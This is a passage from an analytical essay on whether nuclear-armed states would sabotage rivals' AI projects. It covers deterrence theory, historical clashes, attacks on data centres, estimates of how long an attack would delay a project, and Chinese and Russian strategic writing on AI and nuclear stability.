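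*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) reanalysed another of Bell and Miller's findings, that nuclear-armed states start more low-level disputes with states that have no nuclear weapons. That result depended on the statistical method. The paper found a more robust pattern in which other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes.

These studies count military threats, displays of force and fighting, so they miss most sabotage, such as a hack that kills nobody and that the victim never traces. Research on hidden and indirect conflict is closer to the subject and supports the paradox better. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast about their article,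 counts covert action, cyber operations and proxy wars as indirect conflict. *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability*, a statistical study in *Small Wars Journal*, finds that the paradox extends to cyber conflict between states. Nuclear rivals therefore seem to use methods that are easier to deny, though they do not reliably fight more in the open.

### Motive and safety in attacks on AI projects

The paradox assumes that both sides trust their ability to retaliate. A state that fears disarmament no longer trusts its own ability, so its motive for sabotage is strongest when sabotage may be least safe.

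| How a state sees its nuclear retaliation | Motive from disarmament fear | Safety of limited sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Secure now and in future | Weak, though dominance fear may remain | High, if the paradox holds |
| Secure now but likely to fail later | Strong, with a deadline | High at first, then falling |
| Already in doubt | Strong | Low, because the rival has less reason to limit its reply |

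The middle row is the most dangerous for an AI project, because for a time the saboteur has both a motive to attack and protection from reprisal. In the bottom row, the saboteur might mistake preparations for a conventional reprisal for the start of a disarming strike, and fire its missiles before it loses them.

In the earlier worked example, a state that feared only a loss of influence, worth 40, could justify sabotage with a 30 per cent chance of success if the risk of nuclear war stayed below 1.4 per cent (0.3 × 0.2 × 40 = 2.4, less 1 for other costs). A state that feared ending up at its rival's mercy, worth 100, could accept a risk of up to 5 per cent. Doubt about the deterrent would therefore discourage this act of sabotage only if it made nuclear war more than about three and a half times as likely. It might well do that, but nobody has measured the increase, and a frightened government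 could persuade itself that the increase was small.

### Kargil in 1999

In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India recaptured most of the heights near the town of Kargil in about two months of fighting, which killed more than 1,000 people. India ordered its aircraft and soldiers not to cross the line. An Indian government committee later concluded that conventional war was still possible "up to a given threshold", and that Pakistan had exploited this margin.

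Scholars disagree about why India held back. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief of the time, who said that political leaders wanted international support, while Sumit Ganguly argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were the main reason. Bailo and Goldsmith compare the two accounts and do not think the available evidence is enough to decide between them.

In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), Kapur also disputes the usual explanation for Pakistan's boldness, arguing that the paradox does not explain the violence. If escalation to nuclear war had been unlikely, India could have used its stronger army to punish Pakistan. Pakistan could take the risk because a large Indian response would have been so dangerous. Robert Powell later built a model with a similar result. In it, a weaker state that cares more about a dispute can benefit from nuclear danger, because the outcome then depends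 more on resolve than on military strength.

A government losing the AI race could reason the same way and sabotage the leader's project, relying on the fear of nuclear war to keep the reprisal small. But this depends on having usable nuclear weapons, as Pakistan did in 1999. If a rival's AI had already made a state's weapons useless, the state could not rely on that fear, which is another reason to act early.

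### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it described as militant camps, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The two countries then exchanged drone, missile and artillery attacks, and India lost aircraft. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan struck Indian bases the same day, and a ceasefire followed within hours.

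The clash shows that nuclear-armed states can exchange missile strikes deep inside each other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This weakens the assumption that a conventional strike on a data centre would automatically lead to nuclear war. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling*, an article on the conflicts of 2025, argues that nuclear weapons now embolden states to use limited conventional force aggressively, and warns of miscalculation as the threshold for using such force falls.

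However, India and Pakistan had decades of experience with each other's signals, and each could claim a victory at home and stop. American officials also pressed both governments to end the fighting, and no outside power could put similar pressure on the United States and China. A strike meant to prevent a rival from ever gaining decisive power would be harder to present as a limited reprisal. A ceasefire would not give the victim back the project it was fighting for.

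The United States and China might first fight over something other than AGI. *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø, 2025) argues that a limited conventional war in East Asian waters is more likely today than a land war in Europe was during the Cold War, and that such a war might escalate to limited nuclear war. The argument concerns the seas around Taiwan and its neighbours, so it does not show that either government would feel equally free to attack the other's mainland.

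### Volt Typhoon

The best-known example of preparation for sabotage between China and the United States is the work of Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers that Microsoft named in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems in the United States and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. These systems were more useful for causing disruption in a crisis or war than for spying, so the agencies concluded that spying was not the hackers' main purpose.

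The American response was restrained, at least in public. The FBI obtained court orders to remove malware from hundreds of small routers that the hackers had used to hide their traffic, and officials warned companies to search their networks. China denied responsibility, but in April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting the previous December and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

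Volt Typhoon is good evidence that a nuclear-armed state can hack into another's infrastructure without provoking a military response. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because the hackers are not publicly known to have switched anything off. The same kind of access would still help an attacker damage an AI project, since large data centres need steady electricity and cooling.

### Whether cyberattacks provoke escalation

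Wargames and survey experiments suggest that people are less inclined to respond with force to a cyberattack than to a bombing. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, studied American crisis wargames held between 2011 and 2016 and found that players hesitated to use cyberattacks before fighting began and seldom escalated in response to them. In survey experiments that Schneider and Sarah Kreps published in 2019, Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a bombing that caused similar damage.

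Using a proxy may help an attacker less than governments hope. *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* tested how Americans reacted to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors, and found that using proxies had only a modest effect on their reactions. But the public does not decide how to retaliate, and officials with secret intelligence about the attacker might react differently.

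A larger wargame, which Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with 580 players and published in 2023, is more relevant to the fear of disarmament. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own system, and others had both or neither. Teams that feared their own weakness showed no immediate urge to use nuclear weapons first. Teams with the cyber weapon were the greater danger because they tended to trust it too much and attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Some players also responded to the weakness in their own system by delegating or automating the decision to launch.

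This result supports Goldstein and Salib's concern that a threatened government would loosen control of its arsenal. It also suggests that the country with the AI advantage could be more dangerous than the one that fears it, as Burdette and Demelash argue for different reasons. But the players were already in a crisis, and nobody asked them whether they would sabotage an AI laboratory in peacetime.

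### The false alarm over a Chinese ship

The American operation against a Chinese ship mentioned earlier, which began with a false AI-generated report about the ship's cargo, went beyond planning. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) places it during the war with Iran. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.

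The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which made them look like ordinary intelligence. The military launched aircraft, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials checked the underlying evidence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of its four sources said the mistake "almost started a war", but Chinese forces are not known to have responded.

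The incident has only limited bearing on sabotage, since it involved neither an attack on an AI project nor a nuclear threat. But a false report led armed forces to act against a nuclear power's ship before anyone had properly checked the evidence, and a false report about a rival's AI project could likewise prompt action before it was checked. Sending aircraft and a boarding party takes time and involves many people who might notice an error, whereas a small team could carry out a cyberattack before anyone outside it had questioned the intelligence.

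### Familiar conduct and new lines

Espionage is the most familiar method an attacker might use. Governments routinely steal secrets from nuclear-armed rivals, which usually respond with arrests, expulsions and sanctions. Stealing a model's weights would fit this pattern, however valuable the model. Quietly gaining access to a data centre's networks would resemble Volt Typhoon.

There are also precedents for destructive hacking between nuclear-armed states. In 2014 hackers wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, an American film studio. The United States blamed North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons, and responded with sanctions. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014. This is a closer parallel than Stuxnet, because the target was a strategic programme in a nuclear-armed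 state. North Korea is not known to have retaliated with force, but experts disagreed about whether the attacks had caused any of its failed launches. North Korea also could not yet reach the American mainland with a nuclear missile, so the United States was taking less risk than it would with China.

Small acts of physical sabotage may also draw no military response. In March 2024 men working for Russia's Wagner Group set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Britain, a nuclear power, prosecuted them and expelled Russia's defence attaché. A fire at a substation serving an AI data centre might lead to a similar response, particularly if nobody died.

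Sabotage would go beyond familiar conduct if it killed researchers, cut off a city's electricity or destroyed a major data centre with missiles. An attack on AI systems connected to nuclear warning or command would be especially dangerous, because the victim might mistake it for the first step of a disarming strike. The attacker's purpose would also matter. The United States could treat the loss of one training run as a crime against a company, but a campaign to keep it permanently behind in AI might look like an attack on the country.

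Nuclear powers would also have to learn how to handle such campaigns. Krepon considers the early years of a nuclear rivalry the most dangerous, because communication is unreliable and governments improvise their responses to crises. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 could help them learn without first going through a similar crisis, but a government would have to be willing to discuss sabotage that it had strong reason to deny.

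## Whether an attack would stop an AI project

The earlier worked example assumed that a strike on a rival's AI project would remove the danger with probability s, but a real attack would be more likely to delay the project by months. The length of the delay depends on what the attack destroys, because some parts of an AI project take years to replace, while the owner can copy others in minutes.

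### Parts that are slow to replace

Large computing sites take the longest to replace. Buildings at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia took about two years on average to go from the start of construction to nearly full operation, according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory. Epoch AI assumes that installing servers in a finished building takes only three months. The delay after an attack would therefore depend heavily on whether the buildings and their power supply survived.

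Money would be a smaller obstacle. Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion so far, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly a hundred times as much. Electricity is harder to get quickly. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), funded by Google's charitable arm, notes that connecting a large site to the grid can take years in some parts of the United States. Specialised equipment and skilled builders can also be scarce.

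A company can replace lost chips only as fast as factories make them. That limit would hurt China more, because Somala and Bye put Huawei's output of computing power at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Damage to chip production would slow a project's growth but not stop its current work, because existing chips would keep running.

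Experienced staff would also be hard to replace, since few people have run training at the largest scale. But they work for several competing companies, and much of what they know is preserved in code and records.

### Parts that are easy to copy

A trained model is a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary disk drive, so its developer can keep copies in several countries. Code is just as easy to copy. Ideas are even harder to destroy, because researchers at several laboratories often know the same methods.

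However, a saved model still needs chips to run on. If AI systems were doing most of a laboratory's research and the laboratory lost half its chips, it could run only about half as many systems, and its progress would slow even if it lost no data.

The effect of an attack depends on its timing. Losing a computing site before training ends can delay the model. After training, the loss can only limit how many copies of the model run, and a few copies might be enough for some military uses.

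### How concentrated the computing is

The United States had almost three-quarters of the world total as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The gap between the largest single sites is wider, since Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They estimate that Horinger had used about 11 per cent of Huawei's stock of Ascend 910C chips by August 2026.

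Their figures also show that China would find it hard to replace a data center as large as the American Colossus 2. Matching it would take about 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

American computing is spread over many more large sites. Epoch AI's estimates put six American data centres above 400,000 H100 equivalents by mid-June 2026, each more than five times the size of Horinger today. Five companies have held the record for the largest site since August 2024. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, uses six sites with three owners. An attack on the largest American site would therefore badly hurt one or two developers but would not stop their competitors. An attacker would have to hit many sites at about the same time to slow American AI as a whole.

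An American attack would probably delay China longer than a Chinese attack of similar size would delay the United States, because China has fewer large sites and fewer spare chips. This supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a state defending a lead is the more likely attacker. But the comparison assumes the attacker can find the computers that matter, and a country without giant sites may train its models across many ordinary ones.

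### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and another landed near a third in Bahrain, Fortune (2026) reported. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

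Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. The strikes disrupted roughly 60 of its services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments. Amazon divides each region into zones that are supposed to fail independently, but two of the three in the UAE went offline together. Separate zones work well against accidents, which seldom happen in two places on the same day, but less well against an enemy that can choose several targets.

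Recovery took much longer than the first reports suggested. In early March, Amazon warned only that it would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By 30 April, Amazon expected recovery to take several months, and 37 services in the UAE were still listed as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, and was still working on two other Emirati sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

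Most customers in the UAE had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. In Bahrain, Amazon had "exhausted every option" for recovering anything customers had not already moved. An AI developer whose data centers were attacked would likewise keep the work it had copied elsewhere and could lose the rest.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon's data centres because the company supported the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon is replacing the damaged infrastructure but has not said when it will finish. The war also made UAE officials reconsider how and where to build AI data centres, and the country is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt project, one of the biggest outside the United States. *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell,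 Ayyub and Azhari, 2026) attributes this to six people familiar with the plans.

The strikes are weak evidence of whether a state would attack data centres on a nuclear power's own territory. Iran was already under attack by the United States, so it risked much less by hitting American property than a government at peace would. The sites were in two small countries without nuclear weapons. They also served banks and other businesses, and there is no sign that the damage delayed the training of an advanced model. The recovery time is also only a rough guide. Amazon was working in a region at war and could send its customers elsewhere, while a government that thought its survival depended on an AI project would rebuild more urgently.

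The strikes are relevant to American AI projects abroad. An enemy could damage one without hitting American soil, which might seem a smaller step than bombing a data center in Tennessee. These projects may also become very large. Epoch AI has projected that one site in the UAE, built for OpenAI, will hold about 2 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, nearly twice the present capacity of Colossus 2.

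Brookings warns that training clusters are costly and slow to rebuild, and that the United States might have to promise to defend them if many were abroad. No agreement with the host country can guarantee their physical safety. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it infeasible to protect a data centre from a determined state. But Brookings says that stronger buildings, underground sites and air defences are available, though they are expensive and may not withstand sustained attack.

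### A worked example of delay

Suppose a project needs another 12 months of work at full capacity, and an attack destroys 40 per cent of its computing. If the project continues with the remaining 60 per cent and replaces nothing, the work takes 12 / 0.6 = 20 months, a delay of 8 months. Replacement shortens the delay only if it arrives before the work is finished. In general,

delay = L + the smaller of f × R and f × (W + L) / (1 − f)

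where W is the work remaining, L is the work lost in the attack, f is the share of computing lost after the owner has brought in any spare capacity, and R is the time needed to rebuild. W and L are in months at full capacity. The two rebuilding times below are Epoch AI's figures for fitting out a finished building and for constructing a new one, and the other numbers are invented.

| What happens after the attack | Delay in months |
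|---|---|
| The buildings survive and new chips are running in three months | 1.2 |
| New buildings take two years, but the owner borrows computing worth 30 per cent of the original | 1.3 |
| New buildings take two years and there is no spare capacity | 8 |
| As in the row above, and six months of training is lost too | 15.6 |

The same attack can therefore delay a project by five weeks or by well over a year. Spare capacity makes a great difference, and the United States has a lot of it, because companies that run commercial AI services could switch some of their chips to an urgent national project. This would disrupt service for their customers, but the government might accept that. The outcome in the last row is the least likely for a careful developer, because the attack would have to destroy every recent copy of the model. Even with a surviving copy, a developer that suspected tampering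 might have to repeat some training before anyone trusted the result.

An attacker would not know most of these numbers. Satellite images might show that a building had burned down, but not how many chips the owner had in storage or where it kept its backups.

### Delay, theft and repeated attacks

The example also treats the project's capacity as fixed, while real projects are growing. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a project's total computing grew at the same rate, losing 40 per cent would return it to its size about five months earlier (7 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 5.2), and losing 90 per cent would return it to its size about 23 months earlier. Growth may slow, and an attack on power or chip supplies could slow it further, but if growth stayed close to the present rate, even a devastating attack would set the project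 back only a few years.

An attack would therefore probably delay a rival's success but not prevent it, as bombing and sabotage delayed several nuclear programmes. Even a short delay could be valuable. Wang puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of China, and a five-month delay would remove most of that lead if China's own project escaped retaliation.

A state that mainly fears falling behind might gain more by stealing the rival's model. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Delaney doubts that theft would be enough for China, which might lack the chips to compete even if it had the same models.

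Holding a project back for years would take many attacks. At the growth rate above, an attacker would have to destroy 40 per cent of the project's computing about every five months to keep it at its present size. That would mean twelve attacks in five years, with a combined risk of nuclear war of about 46 per cent if each carried the 5 per cent risk used earlier. Before each attack, the attacker would also have to find out where the owner had rebuilt. After the first, the owner would have strong reason to scatter its computing among smaller sites and to hide or protect the rest.

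Wildeford and Delaney note that training may come to depend less on particular facilities as developers learn to divide it among distant data centres. In his later article, Delaney replies that computing is still highly centralised and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money. The fear of another attack could therefore slow a project even if none came.

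## What Chinese and Russian strategists write

Most predictions that China or Russia would attack an American AI project come from Americans. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, for example, supporters of MAIM predict that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin "would not stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent. This is not a report of anything either leader has said. Chinese scholars have published a good deal about AI and their country's nuclear forces, and their articles give some idea of what worries them and how they want China to respond. There is less evidence on Russia.

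### A deterrent that relies on doubt

China has traditionally relied less on having many nuclear weapons than on making an attacker unsure of finding them all. Strategists call this doubt "first strike uncertainty". In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang, writing at Renmin University in Beijing, measures it as the probability that a country that strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation. He argues that foreign governments began to believe in China's deterrent once its missiles could reach them and could move and hide. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, wanted only a "rudimentary means of counter strike".

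Hiding protects a small arsenal much less once an attacker's search is nearly perfect. Suppose, for illustration, that China hid 20 missiles and an attacker had an 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of at least one surviving would be about 99 per cent (1 − 0.8²⁰). If the attacker's chance per missile rose to 95 per cent, that figure would fall to 64 per cent, and at 99 per cent it would fall to 18 per cent. This calculation treats each missile as a separate search, but an AI that learned how Chinese missile units behave might find many missiles from the same clue.

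Wu describes several clues that might help an attacker find China's mobile missiles. In peacetime, China usually kept them in garrisons or underground. A unit firing the DF-21, a medium-range missile, needed six trucks and could fire only from sites surveyed beforehand. But in the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher.

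In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu later used a simplified model of nuclear war to test whether China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found its ability to do so "far from assured" and concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

The finding could imply either less or more fear of AI. Leaders who have doubted for decades that they could retaliate may not panic when a new technology makes retaliation somewhat more doubtful. But if a deterrent was never assured, a smaller loss of capability would be enough to make it fail. China has added hundreds of warheads since 2010, so its margin is probably larger now than in Wu's last case.

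### The dangers that Chinese authors describe

The most detailed Chinese account of how American AI could threaten China's deterrent is *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025), published that spring in the Shanghai journal *Global Review*. Ding and Jiang argue that AI could tip the balance between attack and defence towards the United States by making American bombers and missiles more effective, helping American intelligence find China's missile bases and submarines, and improving the missile defences against whatever China had left after an attack. Ding Yi, a researcher at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University, are academics rather than officials.

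To illustrate tracking, Ding and Jiang describe stealth drones that drop sensors and software that combines the data into a constantly updated picture of mobile missile sites and patrol patterns. On missile defence, they cite Pathfinder, an American system that uses machine learning to analyse data from the radars guarding the northern approaches to North America. They say it has shown that it can track small drones. That is far from stopping intercontinental missiles, although they expect further upgrades to improve the detection of bombers and cruise missiles.

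Chinese authors also worry that the United States could threaten China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, without having to start a nuclear war. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan, then researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), translated passages from Chinese military and academic writing. One author they quote predicts that advanced AI will greatly improve a country's ability to disarm another with conventional weapons, and could replace mutual vulnerability with "unilateral" assured destruction. Another argues that if AI made retaliation less credible, even without making it impossible, the pressure to strike first would increase.

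In the passages that Su and Yuan collected, authors also worry about command systems. They imagine precision weapons destroying the communications centres that a nuclear force depends on, and autonomous software searching an opponent's networks for weaknesses while concealing its own. But they also see AI as a possible defence, since it could detect intrusions and restore damaged networks. According to one passage, states will disguise their mobile launchers, or feed false data to an opponent's AI, so that it fails to recognise the launchers.

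The scholars Tong Zhao and Li Bin wrote in a 2017 Carnegie Endowment collection that an American strike on China's conventional missiles might look like an attempt to disarm China, because some of them are based near nuclear missiles. They thought Chinese experts underrated this risk. AI that found more Chinese launchers without reliably distinguishing nuclear from conventional ones would increase the risk.

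Some Chinese fears come from Western publications. The drone example is from a 2015 article by two American scholars, Austin Long and Brendan Green, and two Chinese military analysts took their list of nuclear uses of AI from an article by the British scholar James Johnson. Agreement between Chinese and Western authors is therefore weak evidence that the threat is real, and better evidence that each side reads the other's work. An American article that exaggerates what AI can do to submarines may make Chinese readers more afraid.

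### Whether they treat disarmament as the main danger

These authors take the possibility of a disarming strike seriously, but most treat it as one danger among several. Ding and Jiang give as much space to the danger that a crisis escalates because commanders trust a machine too much. They mention American work that cut a decision process from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, and warn that an AI trained on very little nuclear data might mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. They also fear an arms race in which each side overestimates the other because it cannot inspect the other's software.

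Qi Haotian (2026), an associate professor at Peking University, writes that better detection may tempt the stronger country to undermine the weaker one's ability to retaliate. If the weaker country doubted that its weapons would survive, it would, at least in theory, have to use them or lose them. Qi fears that a frightened state would launch nuclear weapons early, not that it would attack a laboratory. The essay appears in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection on AI in China and the United States from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

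*美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (Liu and Li, 2024) is about the growing role of AI in American military strategy. Liu Shengxiang, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, and Li Zhihao, a doctoral student there, expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because it is hard to trace and spreads easily. A state that cannot tell who attacked it does not know whom to threaten, and this would remain a problem even if every Chinese missile were safe.

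Despite the individual warnings, Chinese experts are broadly confident that nuclear deterrence between the major powers can remain stable, according to Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026). This was another review of the Chinese literature, written for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group that works on nuclear risk. The experts reason that current uses of AI are limited and that nuclear states already protect their forces by hardening them, hiding them and keeping spares. Their view is close to Fearon's, although he was judging superintelligence rather than existing technology.

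### Remedies short of attacking AI projects

These writings propose stronger nuclear forces, better military AI and international rules as remedies, but not an attack on American AI laboratories.

Ding and Jiang want China to improve its warning and command systems to give its leaders more time to decide, and they describe how it is making its missiles more mobile, better hidden and harder to intercept. They present these measures as part of the policy Xi Jinping set out at the 2022 Communist Party congress, where he called for a powerful system of strategic deterrence and faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces. China faced pressure to respond this way before the current AI boom. Cunningham and Fravel wrote in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American military advances might push China either to expand its forces or to adopt a riskier posture, such as launching on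 warning of an attack.

The other remedy with high-level support is catching up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, predicted that AI would bring a profound military revolution and urged China to use it to overtake its rivals. The Chinese phrase for this kind of overtaking refers to passing another car on a bend, where a slower driver has the best chance to get ahead. A country that hopes to overtake its rivals has a reason to avoid a war that could destroy its AI industry.

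Ding and Jiang also discuss a more aggressive remedy, which is to weaken the surveillance, command and strike systems an enemy would use in a nuclear war. They write that China is developing ways to do this, and they cite Chinese work on submarine hunting, drones, electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons. Yuan adds that Chinese thinking about a war over Taiwan has weighed the benefits and risks of striking first at American satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. These plans target the sensors and links that would guide an attack on China, so if China carried them out, the United States might think that a nuclear attack was about to follow.

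China's official proposals favour restraint. Yuan reports that Beijing promotes agreements not to use AI-enabled weapons against another country's strategic assets, and that a November 2025 white paper called for all relevant weapons to remain under human control. But China declined to endorse international declarations on military AI in 2024 and 2026, and analysts think it wants to keep its options open. Yuan also cites a study which found that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines around the world, an ability that China's own scholars call destabilising.

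The Tsinghua essays offer more modest proposals. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the centre, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. He would rather build on the November 2024 agreement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers could adopt the principle, and it might later cover some very destructive conventional weapons.

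Two other proposals in the collection are relevant to sabotage, although neither mentions sabotage of AI projects. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, warns that governments increasingly cannot tell whether an AI system has failed by accident or been attacked, and may assume the worst. Qi suggests a channel for checking such incidents, meant to establish the facts rather than assign blame. A standard form would record when the problem began, what it affected, how sure each side is of the cause, any signs of disguise and what has been done to contain it. The planned channel for AI incidents between the two governments could serve this purpose. It would help most after a real accident, since a saboteur would have good reason to lie.

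### How seriously Beijing takes AGI

The Chinese articles on nuclear forces are about image recognition, sensors, autonomous weapons and decision aids, all of which exist in some form and do not depend on AGI. The Tsinghua collection has an essay on AGI that does not discuss nuclear weapons, and one by Qi on military AI that does not discuss AGI. In this collection, at least, nobody makes MAIM's central argument, that a rival's future superintelligence could leave China defenceless.

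In the essay on AGI, Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept. He contrasts an American path, which concentrates money and computing power on the models of a few companies, with a Chinese one that spreads AI through industry and government. He thinks the Chinese path is steadier but may bring breakthroughs more slowly. Lu still regards AGI as a strategic matter that could change the distribution of power between countries.

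Jacob Stokes reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion in his CNAS report. He considers four interpretations of what China is doing about AGI and finds that a messy combination of all four fits best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

Delaney thinks that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, many of them currently reject the first premise of the case for a preventive attack, which is that the rival's project will succeed. This makes an early attack less likely, but China could also be taken by surprise. A government that changed its mind after dismissing the danger for years would have less time to strengthen its submarines or negotiate, and might find sabotage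 more tempting.

Chinese complaints about the AI race often concern economic exclusion. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* lists the export controls, investment screening and company blacklists that Washington has used in the name of national security. Lu and Cai's *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025), on the AI rivalry during Donald Trump's second term, proposes that China and the United States manage their competition in basic research and cooperate on risks, including the spread of intelligent weapons. These concerns are closer to dominance fear than to disarmament fear.

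### Russia

Russian leaders feared a disarming strike long before AI became prominent. In March 2018 Putin told the Russian parliament that American missile defences would eventually make Russia's nuclear arsenal worthless if Russia did nothing, and then presented several new weapons designed to get past those defences. A year earlier Alexei Arbatov, a well-known Russian arms control scholar and former member of parliament, and two colleagues had described the official fear of an "air-space attack", in which American aircraft and long-range conventional weapons would strike Russia's strategic forces and command centres.

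In his best-known remark about AI, Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever led in the field would rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned if it became the leader. He therefore favored competing and sharing, but Russia has since fallen far behind in the race.

In December 2022 Putin spoke of American plans for a disarming strike and suggested that Russia might consider adopting the idea. No Chinese or Russian leader has publicly come closer to discussing an attack on a rival's AGI project, but Putin was talking about an enemy's military forces and command centres rather than its technology projects. He may also have wanted mainly to frighten Western governments that were arming Ukraine.

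More recent scholarship gives only indirect evidence. In *俄罗斯人工智能军事化的新进展、动因及安全影响* (2025), Wu Qiong, a lecturer at Ningxia University in China, expects Russia's military use of AI to intensify the arms race with NATO and increase the risk of accidental war. Wu also thinks that Western sanctions, backward chips and the departure of skilled workers will hold Russia back. *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience*, a 2026 Russian journal article, ranks AI among the technologies that are fundamentally changing war and peace, but it is about the American and Chinese armed forces.

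Russia's weakness in AI could make it either more or less likely to attack rival projects. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it cannot hope to compete. This is again a Western inference, and presidential speeches cannot show whether Russian officers share it, or whether they expect AI to find their submarines and mobile launchers. The General Staff's journal *Military Thought* and specialists such as Dmitry Stefanovich, who studies strategic weapons at a Moscow institute, would be better sources.

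### MAIM and public silence

Chinese responses to MAIM by name are hard to find in either English or Chinese. Guancha attacked the CNAS report in response to talk of American strikes, not to the theory that both countries could keep the peace by threatening such strikes. A less prominent reply may well exist in a Chinese journal or in the records of a private meeting. Tsinghua and Brookings alone have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since 2019, and participants in such meetings can discuss ideas they would not publish.

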